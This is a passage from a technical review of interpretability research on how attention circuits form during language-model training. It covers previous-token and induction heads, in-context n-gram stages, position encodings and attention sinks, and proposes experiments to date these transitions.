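| Pythia 1B | 128 | 1.1–6.3 | 1.1–6.3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 10–23 | 52–117 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | By 20 | By 20 |

The earliest public OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its figures give only an upper limit on the timing. In Pythia, both marks fall between the same two checkpoints. Only OLMo shows an order, and it is the reverse of what we would expect from the induction mechanism.

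The likely reason is that a count of 30 heads measures how widespread the pattern has become. An induction circuit may need only one previous-token head, which could form long before the thirtieth. Thirty heads are also 23% of the heads in Pythia but only 12% in OLMo and OLMoE, so the count isn't directly comparable between Pythia and the other two.

The same study also found that selected previous-token heads formed within the first 2.1% of training in all three models. For OLMo, that means by about 64 billion tokens, so its first previous-token head formed well before the model had 30 of them at 117 billion tokens. This limit is too late to show whether the first previous-token head formed before the first induction head.

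The threshold for the count is also low. Xu's sequences are 256 tokens long, so a head that spread the rest of its attention evenly would reach 30 times the baseline with only about 11% of its attention on the previous token. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper about the same models, applied a stricter test at the end of training. It counted heads that attended to the previous token at 50 times the baseline or more, and more selectively than to any other target tested. Only 11 to 13 heads passed in each model. Many of the original 30 were therefore probably weak, mainly followed another attention pattern, or lost this one later.

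The companion paper has finer timing for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and a checkpoint about every 200 steps. For each specialised head, Xu recorded when its output first became highly varied across sequences:

- Five induction heads reached that point between steps 800 and 1,000, with an average of 840.
- Nine previous-token heads reached it between steps 800 and 4,600, with an average of 1,556.

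On average, induction heads again appear first, but the earliest head of each type appears at the same checkpoint. Previous-token heads that appear later cannot have been necessary for the first induction heads. Varied output is also an indirect measure, since a head that attends to its own position can produce it. None of these results dates the first previous-token head closely enough to compare it with the first induction head.

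### Does induction depend on previous-token heads?

The small attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues provide good evidence for the dependence, and *Spectral Probe-Circuits* tests it in larger ones. At the end of training, Xu removed the heads with the strongest previous-token attention and measured accuracy on 2,000 synthetic induction sequences:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after removing random heads |
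|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

In Pythia and OLMo, removing the previous-token heads reduced accuracy to zero, while removing random heads did not reduce it. The result for OLMoE is less clear because removing random heads also eliminated most of the model's correct answers.

The low starting accuracies limit what this experiment can show. OLMo's starting accuracy of 1.00% is 20 correct answers out of 2,000. Removing the previous-token heads eliminated all 20, while removing random heads added 24. The loss of those 20 answers is probably not due to chance, but they are a tiny and perhaps unusual part of the test. The model already got the other 1,980 sequences wrong, so removing heads could not lower its accuracy on them.

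The random controls also have problems. All three control figures are identical to those Xu reports for a different experiment, which removed three or four induction heads. Proper controls should match the number and layers of the heads removed. Both differ between the two experiments, so Xu may have reused the earlier results. In another check on Pythia 1B, accuracy after removing random groups of heads ranged from 0.65% to 36%, depending on which heads the random seed selected, so a single control is not enough.

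Many of the previous-token heads are in the first few layers, where an ablation can damage almost everything the model does. A model with such broad damage would also score 0%. The test would be much stronger if it measured the log-probability of the correct token and the damage to ordinary text prediction, and if it used several properly matched control groups.

The 124-million-parameter model would have been better suited to the group ablation, because it started at 16.1%, but Xu removed heads only one at a time in that model. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered that figure by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. Other heads may have supplied the same information as the previous-token head that was removed.

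Even a flawless ablation at the end of training could not distinguish between the two hypotheses, because under both, the finished circuit depends on previous-token heads regardless of when those heads formed.

### Which part makes the change sudden?

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how the parts interact during learning by supplying some of them from the start. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a synthetic task. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to give. The model first learned to guess between the two labels, plateaued at 50% accuracy, and then improved abruptly to almost 100%.

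Singh and colleagues grouped the steps of the induction circuit into a previous-token part (attending to the previous token and copying it forward), a matching part (finding the right label) and an output part (copying that label to the output). They then *clamped* selected parts, replacing the relevant activations with correct ones throughout training while the rest of the network learned normally.

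| What the researchers supplied | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Abruptly, after a plateau |
| Attention to the previous token | Abruptly, with little change |
| The whole previous-token part | More abruptly, in a little over a third of the time |
| The output part | Abruptly, after a short plateau, in about a quarter of the time |
| The previous-token and output parts | Almost smoothly |
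| The previous-token and matching parts | Smoothly |

A small version of their mathematical model explains why supplying parts can remove the jump. Suppose the parts have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, all with a target of 1, and the circuit works only as well as their product. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, so training changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three strengths start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. Each part improves slowly at first because the other two are weak, then faster as all three grow. If the researchers fix $b$ and $c$ at 1, the rate starts at 0.9 then falls steadily, so $a$ improves smoothly with no plateau.

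These experiments favour the second hypothesis, at least for this task. When the researchers supplied the output part, the model still improved abruptly while it learned the previous-token and matching parts together. When they also supplied the previous-token part, most of the abruptness disappeared. They showed that the matching and output parts develop more or less smoothly in isolation. They did not show this for the previous-token part, because none of the clamps they describe leaves only that part to learn.

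The main reason to expect a separate transition also doesn't apply to this task. In natural text, information about the previous token can improve predictions at almost every position. Here, the model was trained only to predict the final label, so that information was useful only for solving the task.

Results on natural text fit part of this account. Smeared keys, which serve the same function as a previous-token head, made in-context learning appear earlier in two-layer models. Smearing keys is closer to supplying the whole previous-token part than to supplying only its attention pattern, and in the synthetic task only supplying the whole part made a large difference. Baherwani and colleagues' patching experiments in Pythia also suggest that previous-token and copying heads develop together, since the model needed attention patterns from later in training for both.

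In Singh and colleagues' mathematical model, the measured progress of one part jumps when all the parts learn together, even though that part would improve smoothly if the others were already in place. A sudden rise in previous-token scores during normal training would therefore not show that previous-token heads have a transition of their own.

### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

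A decisive experiment would prevent induction heads from forming while leaving the text and the first layer unchanged. The two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues is a sensible place to start because its normal development is known. For each seed, researchers would train three versions with the same initial weights and data order:

1. **Normal:** the model trains as before.
2. **Induction blocked:** second-layer heads cannot attend to any token that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token. In "Dr Varga rang Dr", a second-layer head at the final "Dr" cannot attend to "Varga".
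3. **Control:** second-layer heads lose access to the same number of earlier positions, chosen at random.

The blocked model might get around the restriction, for example by reading "Varga" from the next position, where a first-layer head could have copied it. The researchers would therefore need to confirm that this model never learns to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. They should also check that the control still forms induction heads at about the usual time.

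The hypotheses then make different predictions:

| Measurement | Separate transition | Part of induction-head formation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token scores with induction blocked | Rise at about the normal time, to a similar level | Stay low, or rise much later |
| Scores in normal training | Complete most of their rise before induction scores start to rise | Rise mainly alongside induction scores |
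| Effect of removing the heads before induction begins | Harms predictions that depend on the last two tokens | Does little harm |

If blocking induction gave an intermediate result, such as scores of 0.3 compared with 0.9 in normal training, ordinary prediction could explain the early rise and induction could explain most of the later sharpening.

Saving the model each time the step count grew by 5%, from step 500 to step 17,000, would produce about 70 checkpoints per run. Repeating the run with ten seeds would show whether the events happen in the same order each time. The researchers should score every first-layer head at every checkpoint and decide in advance what score qualifies a head as a previous-token head. A second set of runs with MLPs would test whether the answer holds in a more standard architecture.

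A first check on existing models would take less compute. Researchers could score every head in the ten-seed Pythia runs at steps 128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. If the first previous-token head consistently appeared at least one checkpoint before the first induction head, that would establish their order, but not whether one caused the other. If both first appeared between the same two checkpoints, their order would remain unknown.

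The formation of previous-token heads would count as a separate transition only if their scores also rose over a short stretch of training in the blocked runs. If the scores instead rose slowly over several doublings, the formation of these heads would be a gradual preparation for induction heads.

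## Do language models pass through stages of in-context n-gram prediction?

Small transformers trained on artificial sequences pass through stages of in-context n-gram prediction. They first predict from how often each token has occurred in the context, then from what followed the current token, and then, if this helps with the task, from what followed the last two or more tokens. The loss levels off at each stage and falls quickly between stages. Nobody has shown this progression in a model trained on text. Some models trained on text have attention heads that use longer contexts, but the existing studies either trace memorised n-grams or examine only fully trained models.

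### Memorised and counted n-grams

An *n-gram* is a sequence of $n$ tokens. A bigram has two tokens and a trigram has three. A model can memorise common n-grams in its weights, so that "Press" becomes likely after "Associated" in any text. It can also count which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the last $n-1$ tokens in the text it is reading, which works even for tokens that never occurred together in training.

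The sequence a b a c a b a shows how much the length of the match matters:

| Method | What the model counts | Top prediction after the final "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | All tokens so far | a (4 of 7) |
| Bigram | Tokens that followed "a" | b (2 of 3) |
| Trigram | Tokens that followed "b a" | c (1 of 1) |

Each method needs different attention heads:

- **Unigram counting** needs one head that attends equally to every token and copies what it finds.
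- **Bigram counting** needs the induction circuit. If the induction head divides its attention equally between the three tokens that followed "a", its output is two thirds "b" and one third "c".
- **Trigram counting** needs information from further back. The position of "c" must hold both of the tokens before it, and the final position must hold its own token and the one before. An *in-context n-gram head* can then compare the two pairs.

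Memorised n-grams need a simpler mechanism than in-context ones. A model can store bigrams without any attention heads, because the current token alone determines the prediction. A simple trigram needs only one head that reads an earlier token.

### Plateaus in models trained on Markov chains

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. They drew new probabilities at random for every sequence, so the model could not succeed by memorising which token usually follows another. For example, "b" might follow "a" 80% of the time in one sequence and only 10% in the next.

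There were only two or three different tokens. If token $i$ has been followed by something $N_i$ times, and by token $j$ on $c_{ij}$ of those occasions, the best estimate with $k$ possible tokens is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

For a b a c a b a, this gives "b" a probability of 3/6, "c" 2/6 and "a" 1/6. Adding 1 to each count gives a nonzero probability even to tokens that haven't yet followed "a".

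The models started by giving every token the same probability. Their loss soon fell to the level of unigram counting, barely improved for a long time, and then fell quickly to near the best possible value. Different strategies can have the same loss, so Edelman and colleagues also measured how far the models' predictions were from each strategy's. During the second fall, the predictions moved away from unigram counting and towards bigram counting. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. One-layer transformers never made the second improvement.

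The unigram stage, a useful but incomplete solution, seems to delay the learning of bigram counting, which is a better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where unigram counts carried no information, the models learned bigram counting much faster, even as measured on the original kind of chain.

A simplified model suggests how this happens. The second layer starts learning to match tokens before the first layer learns where to attend. Until the second layer has made some progress, the first layer gets little information about which position to attend to, and tends to favour the current one. When the first layer attends to the current position and the second layer doesn't yet match anything, the two together compute unigram counts. Edelman and colleagues note that the evidence for this order of learning is less clear in the full transformers.

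They also trained a transformer with three heads per layer on sequences where the next token depended on the last two. Its predictions went through four stages: equal probabilities for all tokens, then unigrams, bigrams and trigrams. Models with only one head per layer did no better than bigram counting, perhaps because a single first-layer head could not supply both preceding tokens.

### Why training stalls at the simpler solutions

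Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, offer an explanation for the plateaus. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer on data where the next token depends on the previous $n-1$ tokens, and proved that solutions that count shorter n-grams are *near-stationary points*, settings of the weights where the gradient of the loss is almost zero. Training uses the gradient to update the weights, so they change very slowly there.

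Their proof starts from a formula for the gradient with respect to any weight $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\left(p_\theta(s)-p(s)\right)\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

Here $p_\theta(s)$ is the model's probability for token $s$, and $p(s)$ is the true probability. The gradient is zero if the model's errors cancel across all the cases that a change in $\theta$ would affect.

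Suppose "c" follows "b a" 90% of the time and "c a" 10% of the time, and the two contexts are equally common. A model that uses only the final "a" will give "c" a probability of 50% in both contexts, which is 40 points too low after "b a" and 40 points too high after "c a". A weight change that raises the probability of "c" after every "a" reduces the first error and increases the second by the same amount.

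To distinguish the two cases, the model would need a first-layer head that supplies the earlier token and a second layer that compares it. The solution that Varre and colleagues constructed has neither. Adding only one has no effect, so the gradient does not move the model towards either. Once random variation in training or the curvature of the loss has produced a little of both, each makes the other more useful and the loss falls quickly.

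In their experiment, the model had two heads in the first layer and learned to count trigrams in sequences of 32 tokens, with a vocabulary of five. During the bigram plateau, both heads attended to the previous token. The second head then switched to the token two positions back, and the loss fell. A count of previous-token heads would therefore have gone down just as the model improved. In another run, on data that required 4-grams, the plateaus lined up with the losses of unigram, bigram, trigram and 4-gram counting.

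The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely long sequences and all-or-nothing attention. It describes points in the loss landscape rather than the path training takes between them, so it cannot predict how long a plateau lasts. It also does not fully explain the order of the stages. Varre and colleagues extend the result to solutions that match only the token two positions back, which in their data is as informative on average as the most recent token. In the experiments, however, models learned to use the most recent token first.

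Other work does predict the length of the plateau. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, on a minimal task requiring an induction head, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context would roughly quadruple that time. Growth was closer to proportional on Zucchet and colleagues' simpler problem, and in pretraining on text, longer contexts reduced the number of steps. The plateau length on one artificial task is therefore a poor guide to when a transition will occur in a language model.

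### Two ways to look further back

Models trained on a different artificial task learned to count trigrams using another arrangement of attention heads. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, generated random artificial languages, each defined by a small machine that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. Each training example contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the model had to predict each next symbol. None of the test languages appeared in training.

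In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. Layer 2 copies each token one position forward, and layer 3 can then copy that information forward again, so each position holds the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. It showed no preference for symbols that the machine had produced from the same hidden state, although we might expect one if the model were working out the structure of the language.

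Akyürek and colleagues give behavioural evidence for trigram counting. They compared the models' predictions with those of several known methods using *total variation distance*, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. A 12-layer transformer was closer to trigram counting (0.21) than to a standard algorithm for inferring the hidden machine (0.31). A two-layer transformer was closer to bigram counting (0.20) than to trigram counting (0.25). These are differences between finished models of different depths, and they leave the learning dynamics as an open question.

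Searching a language model for heads that attend two positions back can miss trigram counting. The search would work on Varre and colleagues' model, which used one head for each distance, side by side in the same layer, but not on the eight-layer model, where both heads attend only one position back.

Akyürek and colleagues also built fixed n-gram heads into models with 340 million parameters and trained the models on ordinary text. The heads reduced perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by up to 6.7%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.07. Longer matches evidently help predict real text, so ordinary language models could lower their loss by learning to use them, but this result doesn't show that they do.

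### The change may be a matter of degree

These accounts all treat a match as all or nothing. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an induction circuit can also use partial matches. With five possible tokens there are 25 pairs, so a sequence of 64 tokens contains each pair only two or three times on average. Because exact matches are this scarce, a sensible predictor also gives some weight to places where only one of the two tokens matches.

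For contexts of two tokens, the simplest version of their formula gives each earlier position $s$ a weight of

$$w_s = \exp\left(\beta_1 m_1 + \beta_2 m_2\right).$$

Here $m_1$ is 1 if the token just before $s$ matches the current token and 0 otherwise, and $m_2$ is defined the same way for the token before that. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each match counts. The probability of a token is the total weight of the positions where it occurs, divided by the total weight of all positions.

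In a b a c a b a, five positions have two tokens before them. The "c" matches on both tokens, the second "b" matches only on the most recent one, and the three remaining "a"s match on neither. The prediction then depends on the two values:

| $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | a | b | c | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | Unigram counting |
| 3 | 0 | 6.9% | 46.5% | 46.5% | Bigram counting |
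| 3 | 1 | 3.9% | 25.9% | 70.3% | A mixture |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 94.6% | Trigram counting |

("b" and "c" tie in the second row because the first "b" has only one token before it and is left out.) A model could go from bigram to trigram counting by steadily increasing $\beta_2$, with no point where a new stage begins.

D'Angelo and colleagues found this behaviour in trained models, including a standard two-layer transformer with an MLP. The first layer had one head for each of the two previous tokens, and the second layer divided its attention between full and partial matches. When they generated data in which contexts with the same most recent token tended to have similar continuations, the models whose weights they examined relied more on that token than on the older one. If the sequence started with a special marker token, the models could also attend to the marker, which has the same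 effect as adding a small constant to every count.

These measurements come from the end of training, so they don't contradict the plateaus that Edelman and colleagues and Varre and colleagues observed. A model that uses partial matches at the end of training might have started doing so suddenly or gradually. The stages may also be less distinct in text, because a Markov chain task requires the same match length everywhere, while predicting ordinary text takes one token of context at some points and many at others. Improvements at different points could overlap and blur the plateaus.

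### What a model trained on text memorised

Hoogland and colleagues' 3-million-parameter language model went through stages that resemble those in the artificial tasks, but it memorised its n-grams from the training data. It learned token pairs in stage LM1 and common sequences of three and four tokens in LM2. This was thousands of steps before its induction heads formed in LM4, and so before it could reliably match even one token in its context. Evidence that a model learns short n-grams before long ones is therefore not enough to show that it went through stages of in-context counting.

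Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied which heads held the memorised sequences. They refined the LLC in two ways. The *weight-refined* version perturbs only the weights of one component, such as a head. The *data-refined* version measures the effect on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two without otherwise changing the estimator.

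The curves for individual heads were similar at first, then separated into groups that matched what the heads did at the end of training. Of the 16 heads, two were previous-token heads, two were induction heads and one attended mainly to the current token. Wang and colleagues called the other 11 *multigram heads*. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

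To see what a head did, they ablated it and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. The multigram heads helped predict many specific phrases. One head helped with "Associated Press" and other expressions from news articles, and another with "years ago" and hyphenated phrases such as "first-ever". In the second layer, heads that supported more multigrams tended to have a higher LLC, while the induction heads had a low one. We would expect this if the LLC measures how much information a head stores, because a copying rule takes less information to store than a long list of phrases.

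Later in training, some of these heads began to work together in what Wang and colleagues call the *multigram circuit*. Until about the end of LM3 (step 8,500), multigram heads in both layers seem to have stored simple sequences independently. The first-layer heads then lost some of their sequences and began to supply information to the second layer. At step 8,500, for example, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head made this prediction, and the first-layer head predicted "ago" only as the end of words like "Santiago".

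The best causal evidence involves a second-layer head that closes brackets. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to this head. Late in training, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets but barely affected brackets without nesting. The first-layer heads had therefore come to support the harder task of closing nested brackets.

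The formation of the multigram circuit is a candidate transition with a partly tested mechanism. Its timing is imprecise because the composition between the two layers rose during the long stage LM4, and nobody has shown that the change was abrupt. The circuit also mostly handles memorised patterns. Even bracket matching, which depends on the context, uses fixed pairs such as "(" and ")" that the model learned during training.

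The study also cannot show how many tokens the two induction heads match, because Wang and colleagues counted any continuation of a repeated sequence as an induction pattern, whether the repeat was two tokens long or ten. They found that one induction head formed several thousand steps after the other and was more important for code. A second rise in a model's ability to continue repeated text could therefore come from another induction head, with no change in the number of tokens matched.

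### Induction heads that use more context

Large language models have attention heads that choose between several possible continuations. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested fully trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They arranged a few random tokens in several fixed orders and repeated these chunks in a random sequence. For example, with the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", "c" leads to "a" in one chunk and "b" in another. A head that attends to everything that has followed "c" cannot predict which comes next.

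Some induction heads did that throughout the sequence. Others, in later layers, learned as the sequence progressed to attend to the continuation from the right kind of chunk. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

The researchers also removed a single previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right kind of chunk. The removed head must therefore have carried information about more than one earlier token, directly or indirectly. This fits the arrangement that Akyürek and colleagues found, in which a series of previous-token heads passes information forward one position at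 a time.

These results don't establish strict n-gram matching. In the example above, "c b" leads to "a" inside the third chunk, but to "c" if the first chunk comes before the second, so two tokens of context are not always enough. On ordinary sentences, one of the same heads attended to "Antonio" more than "Francisco" after "San" when the text had just mentioned the Alamo. The two tokens before the prediction don't determine that choice, so the head probably relied on meaning.

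Saanum and colleagues repeated parts of the study on four models from other families, so this ability is probably not unique to Qwen2.5. They didn't examine intermediate training checkpoints, so the heads could have formed together with the first induction heads, in a separate transition, or gradually over most of the run.

### A test for the shift to longer matches

The missing evidence is a change, at a known point in training, from matching one token to matching several in a model trained on text. A test for this change needs sequences of random tokens on which the two methods give different predictions.

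Each test sequence could contain the fragment "A B C" once and "D B E" twice, in random order and separated by other random tokens that never repeat. The letters stand for tokens drawn afresh each time. The sequence would end in one of three ways, where X is a token that hasn't appeared before:

| Ending | One-token matching | Two-token matching |
|---|---|---|
| A B | Favours E by 2 to 1 | Favours C |
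| X B | Favours E by 2 to 1 | Finds no full match, so at best falls back to one token |
| A X | Finds no match | Finds no full match |

The score is the log-probability of C minus that of E. A model that counts only what followed B should score about −0.69, the logarithm of one half, on both of the first two endings. As longer matching develops, the score for "A B" should rise above zero while the score for "X B" stays the same. In the simplest form of D'Angelo and colleagues' formula, the difference between the two scores is exactly $\beta_2$, the weight on the older token. The third ending, "A X", shows whether both tokens must match. If the model favours C after this ending, a match on the older token alone is enough.

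Researchers could run this test now on the ten-seed Pythia models, but those checkpoints are far apart at the steps that matter most, so a precise date would require new runs. For the 3-million-parameter model, the 5% spacing suggested for the previous-token experiment would give about 95 checkpoints between steps 500 and 50,000. Researchers would also record the ordinary prefix-matching scores at each checkpoint to see whether longer matching began with the induction heads or after them. A model this small might never learn to match two tokens, in which case the test would need a larger one.

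If the difference rose in less than one doubling of training, well after the induction heads had formed, that would support a separate transition. If it rose over four or five doublings, that would mean the weight on the older token grew gradually. If it rose together with the prefix-matching scores, longer matching would be part of the formation of induction heads.

To verify the mechanism, the researchers would then look for the heads that supply the older token, which may attend two positions back or form a chain of previous-token heads. Removing these heads after the shift should make the model favour E again after "A B", while C and E together remain much more likely than other tokens. General damage, or the loss of the induction heads themselves, would make both C and E less likely. Before the shift, removing the same heads should leave the preference for E unchanged.

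## Does the use of position appear abruptly?

An attention head needs information about token order to look one or two positions back. If a model started using this information abruptly, the change could affect many circuits at once. The most direct evidence comes from one small language model, in which position began to matter at about step 900, though the structure behind it developed gradually.

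*Attention sinks* are a separate candidate transition that also involves position. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. In one larger model, the share of such heads rose from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints, but those checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so the rise may have been gradual.

### How models receive position

Without a source of order, attention scores depend on what the tokens are, not where they are. The *causal mask*, which stops each position from attending to later ones, is the only such source that all left-to-right models share. Most designs add another, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main options.

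With *learned embeddings*, the model learns a vector $p_i$ for each position and adds it to the token's vector $e_i$, so the residual stream starts as $e_i + p_i$. Heads in any layer can then read the position from the residual stream. GPT-2 works this way.

*Rotary encoding*, which Pythia and the OLMo models use, adds nothing to the residual stream. Instead, every head rotates its queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, and the score becomes

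$$q_i\,R_{j-i}\,k_j^{\top},$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is a fixed rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. Suppose the rotation is one radian per position in two dimensions, and a head's weights align the query and key best at a distance of one. The score is then proportional to $\cos(d-1)$ at distance $d$: 0.54 for the current token, 1 for the previous one, 0.54 for the one before that and −0.42 at distance three.

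A model with no position encoding can get position information only from the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, which distinguishes it from later tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/2 at position 2 and 1/10 at position 10, so the size of the first token's contribution indicates the position. Models without position encoding have only slightly higher loss than models with it. In models of about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues measured a final loss of 3.81 with no encoding, 3.79 with learned embeddings and 3.73 with rotary encoding.

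A test designed for one of these methods doesn't work on the others. Researchers can set the vectors $p_i$ to zero and see what the model can no longer do, but a rotary model has no such vectors. Switching off the rotation would change the attention scores in every head of every layer. In a model without a position encoding, researchers could only remove the causal mask, which would reveal the tokens the model is supposed to predict.

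The methods also differ in what the model must learn. Learned embeddings start as random numbers, so the model must develop both useful vectors and attention heads that use them. Rotary encoding gives the model the distances between tokens from the start of training, so it only has to develop the heads.

### When learned embeddings begin to matter

Hoogland and colleagues studied a 3-million-parameter language model with learned embeddings for 1,024 positions. At checkpoints throughout training, they set all of these embeddings to zero and measured the loss at 13 positions in the text, from 1 to 1,000. Zeroing the embeddings made a negligible difference at all 13 positions until the start of stage LM2, at about step 900. After that, the loss without the embeddings diverged from the normal loss.

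This timing makes sense because the model was moving from learning token pairs, which require only the current token, to learning longer sequences, which depend on order.

The ablation shows roughly when the model starts using position, but it doesn't show that the change is abrupt. LM2 lasts until step 6,500, almost three doublings of training, and Hoogland and colleagues don't quantify how fast the gap widened.

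Setting the position vectors to zero can also do damage unrelated to order. Once the vectors are large, removing them changes the size of the residual stream and takes away what they have in common, so later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Replacing every vector with the average would remove only the differences between positions. The first position is a partial check, because there is no order to use there. If zeroing raises the loss there too, some of the effect is general damage.

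Hoogland and colleagues' results for a regression model suggest that "the use of position" may cover several developments. Near the end of a stage that ran from step 1,000 to step 40,000, several of the model's heads settled into attention patterns that were the same for every input and so depended only on position. Its positional embeddings began to collapse into fewer dimensions around the same time. In the language model, positional embeddings became useful much earlier.

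### Regular curves and random walks

Hoogland and colleagues also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to examine how the language model's positional vectors were arranged. Across snapshots at steps 0, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400, the vectors gradually formed Lissajous curves, the smooth looping curves made by plotting one wave against another.

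These curves look like evidence of organisation, but a random walk produces them too. In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus an independent random step. PCA turns a long walk in many dimensions into waves, and the share of the variance along the $k$th component is proportional to $1/k^2$. The first component's share is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\dots} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 61\%.$$

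Hoogland and colleagues raise this objection themselves. The curves alone show little more than that neighbouring positions have similar vectors.

The variance is more informative. At step 6,400, the first component accounted for 94.2% of it. Independent random vectors would give about 1% and a random walk about 61%, so the embeddings probably lay close to a line, as Hoogland and colleagues infer. This rules out a pure random walk, but not a walk that drifts steadily in one direction. Training the same model on shuffled text, where order carries no information about the next token, would be a useful control. If the line still formed, its presence would not be evidence that the model uses order.

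Position vectors that lie on a line could help a head attend to recent tokens. If the vector for position $j$ is $j$ times some fixed vector, a head can add a term $aj$ to its scores, which multiplies the attention by $e^a$ with each later position. With $a = 1$ and no other influences, the current token gets 63% of the attention, the previous one 23% and the one before that 9%. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that an arrangement like this would make it easier for one head to learn common token sequences.

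However, a straight line isn't enough to produce a previous-token head, because the scores keep rising up to the current token. To favour the previous token, the head needs some curvature, which could come from the remaining 6% of the variance or from the model's normalisation. Even in this model, we therefore can't use the time when the vectors approach a line to date the formation of previous-token heads.

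### Order in rotary models and models without an encoding

Xu provides some indirect evidence about the three rotary models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Besides previous-token heads, Xu counted heads that attend mainly to their own position. The first checkpoint with at least 30 of these was at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 52 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. Xu's milestone for previous-token heads came at the same checkpoint in Pythia and OLMoE, but later in OLMo.

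Heads that attend to the current token may not use position at all. In Xu's test sequences, the current token also appears once earlier, so a head that attends to matching tokens could split its attention equally between the two copies and still easily pass the test.

A fairer comparison would change the text instead of the model. At each checkpoint, researchers could shuffle every token in the context except the current one and measure how much the loss rises. Shuffling should make no difference to a model that uses only the current token, or only which words have occurred, but it should raise the loss of a model that uses their order. This test works for any position encoding, and it would be especially informative for models without one, because they have to learn to infer order from the causal mask alone.

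### Attention sinks form under every encoding

To measure sinks, Gu and colleagues averaged the attention that the first token receives from all $T$ positions in a sequence:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1}.$$

Here $A_{i,1}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the first token. They counted a head as a sink if $\alpha$ was above 0.3 and reported the share of heads that were sinks, measured on 100 sequences of 64 tokens.

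In the standard run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or about 1 to 2 billion tokens, and then became more common. At the end of training, 18% of heads were sinks. Learning rate warmup had ended by step 100, so it is unlikely to explain when the sinks appeared.

Sinks also formed with learned embeddings and in 20% of heads in the model with no position encoding, so their appearance does not indicate that a model has learned to use its position encoding.

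The sink can also form at positions other than the first. When the researchers put the same token at the second or third position of every training sequence, the sink moved to that position. When they randomised the first two tokens, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 2% on the first.

The encoding does matter for an unusual input, a single token repeated throughout the sequence. The sinks then disappeared from the Llama and Mistral models, which use rotary encoding, but remained in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL. In a rotary model, identical tokens produce the same residual stream at every position, so nothing distinguishes the first. GPT-2 XL uses learned position embeddings, which keep the positions distinct even when the tokens are identical.

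### The jump in OLMo 1B

Xu describes the share of sink heads as rising in a sharp phase transition in OLMo and gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. The table gives each model's steepest rise between the available shares. The Pythia figure at 21 billion tokens comes from adding up Xu's counts for each layer.

| Model | Interval (billion tokens) | Share of sink heads | Average rise per doubling of training |
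|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3–21 | 10.9% to 29.7% | 11 points |
| OLMo 1B | 117–264 | 7.4% to 70.3% | 54 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 419–838 | 50.8% to 69.9% | 19 points |

The high average rate in OLMo is a real difference between these runs, because choosing different checkpoints inside the interval could not change it. But the average rate is not enough to tell whether the share jumped, since the share could have risen within a few hundred steps or climbed steadily for 70,000.

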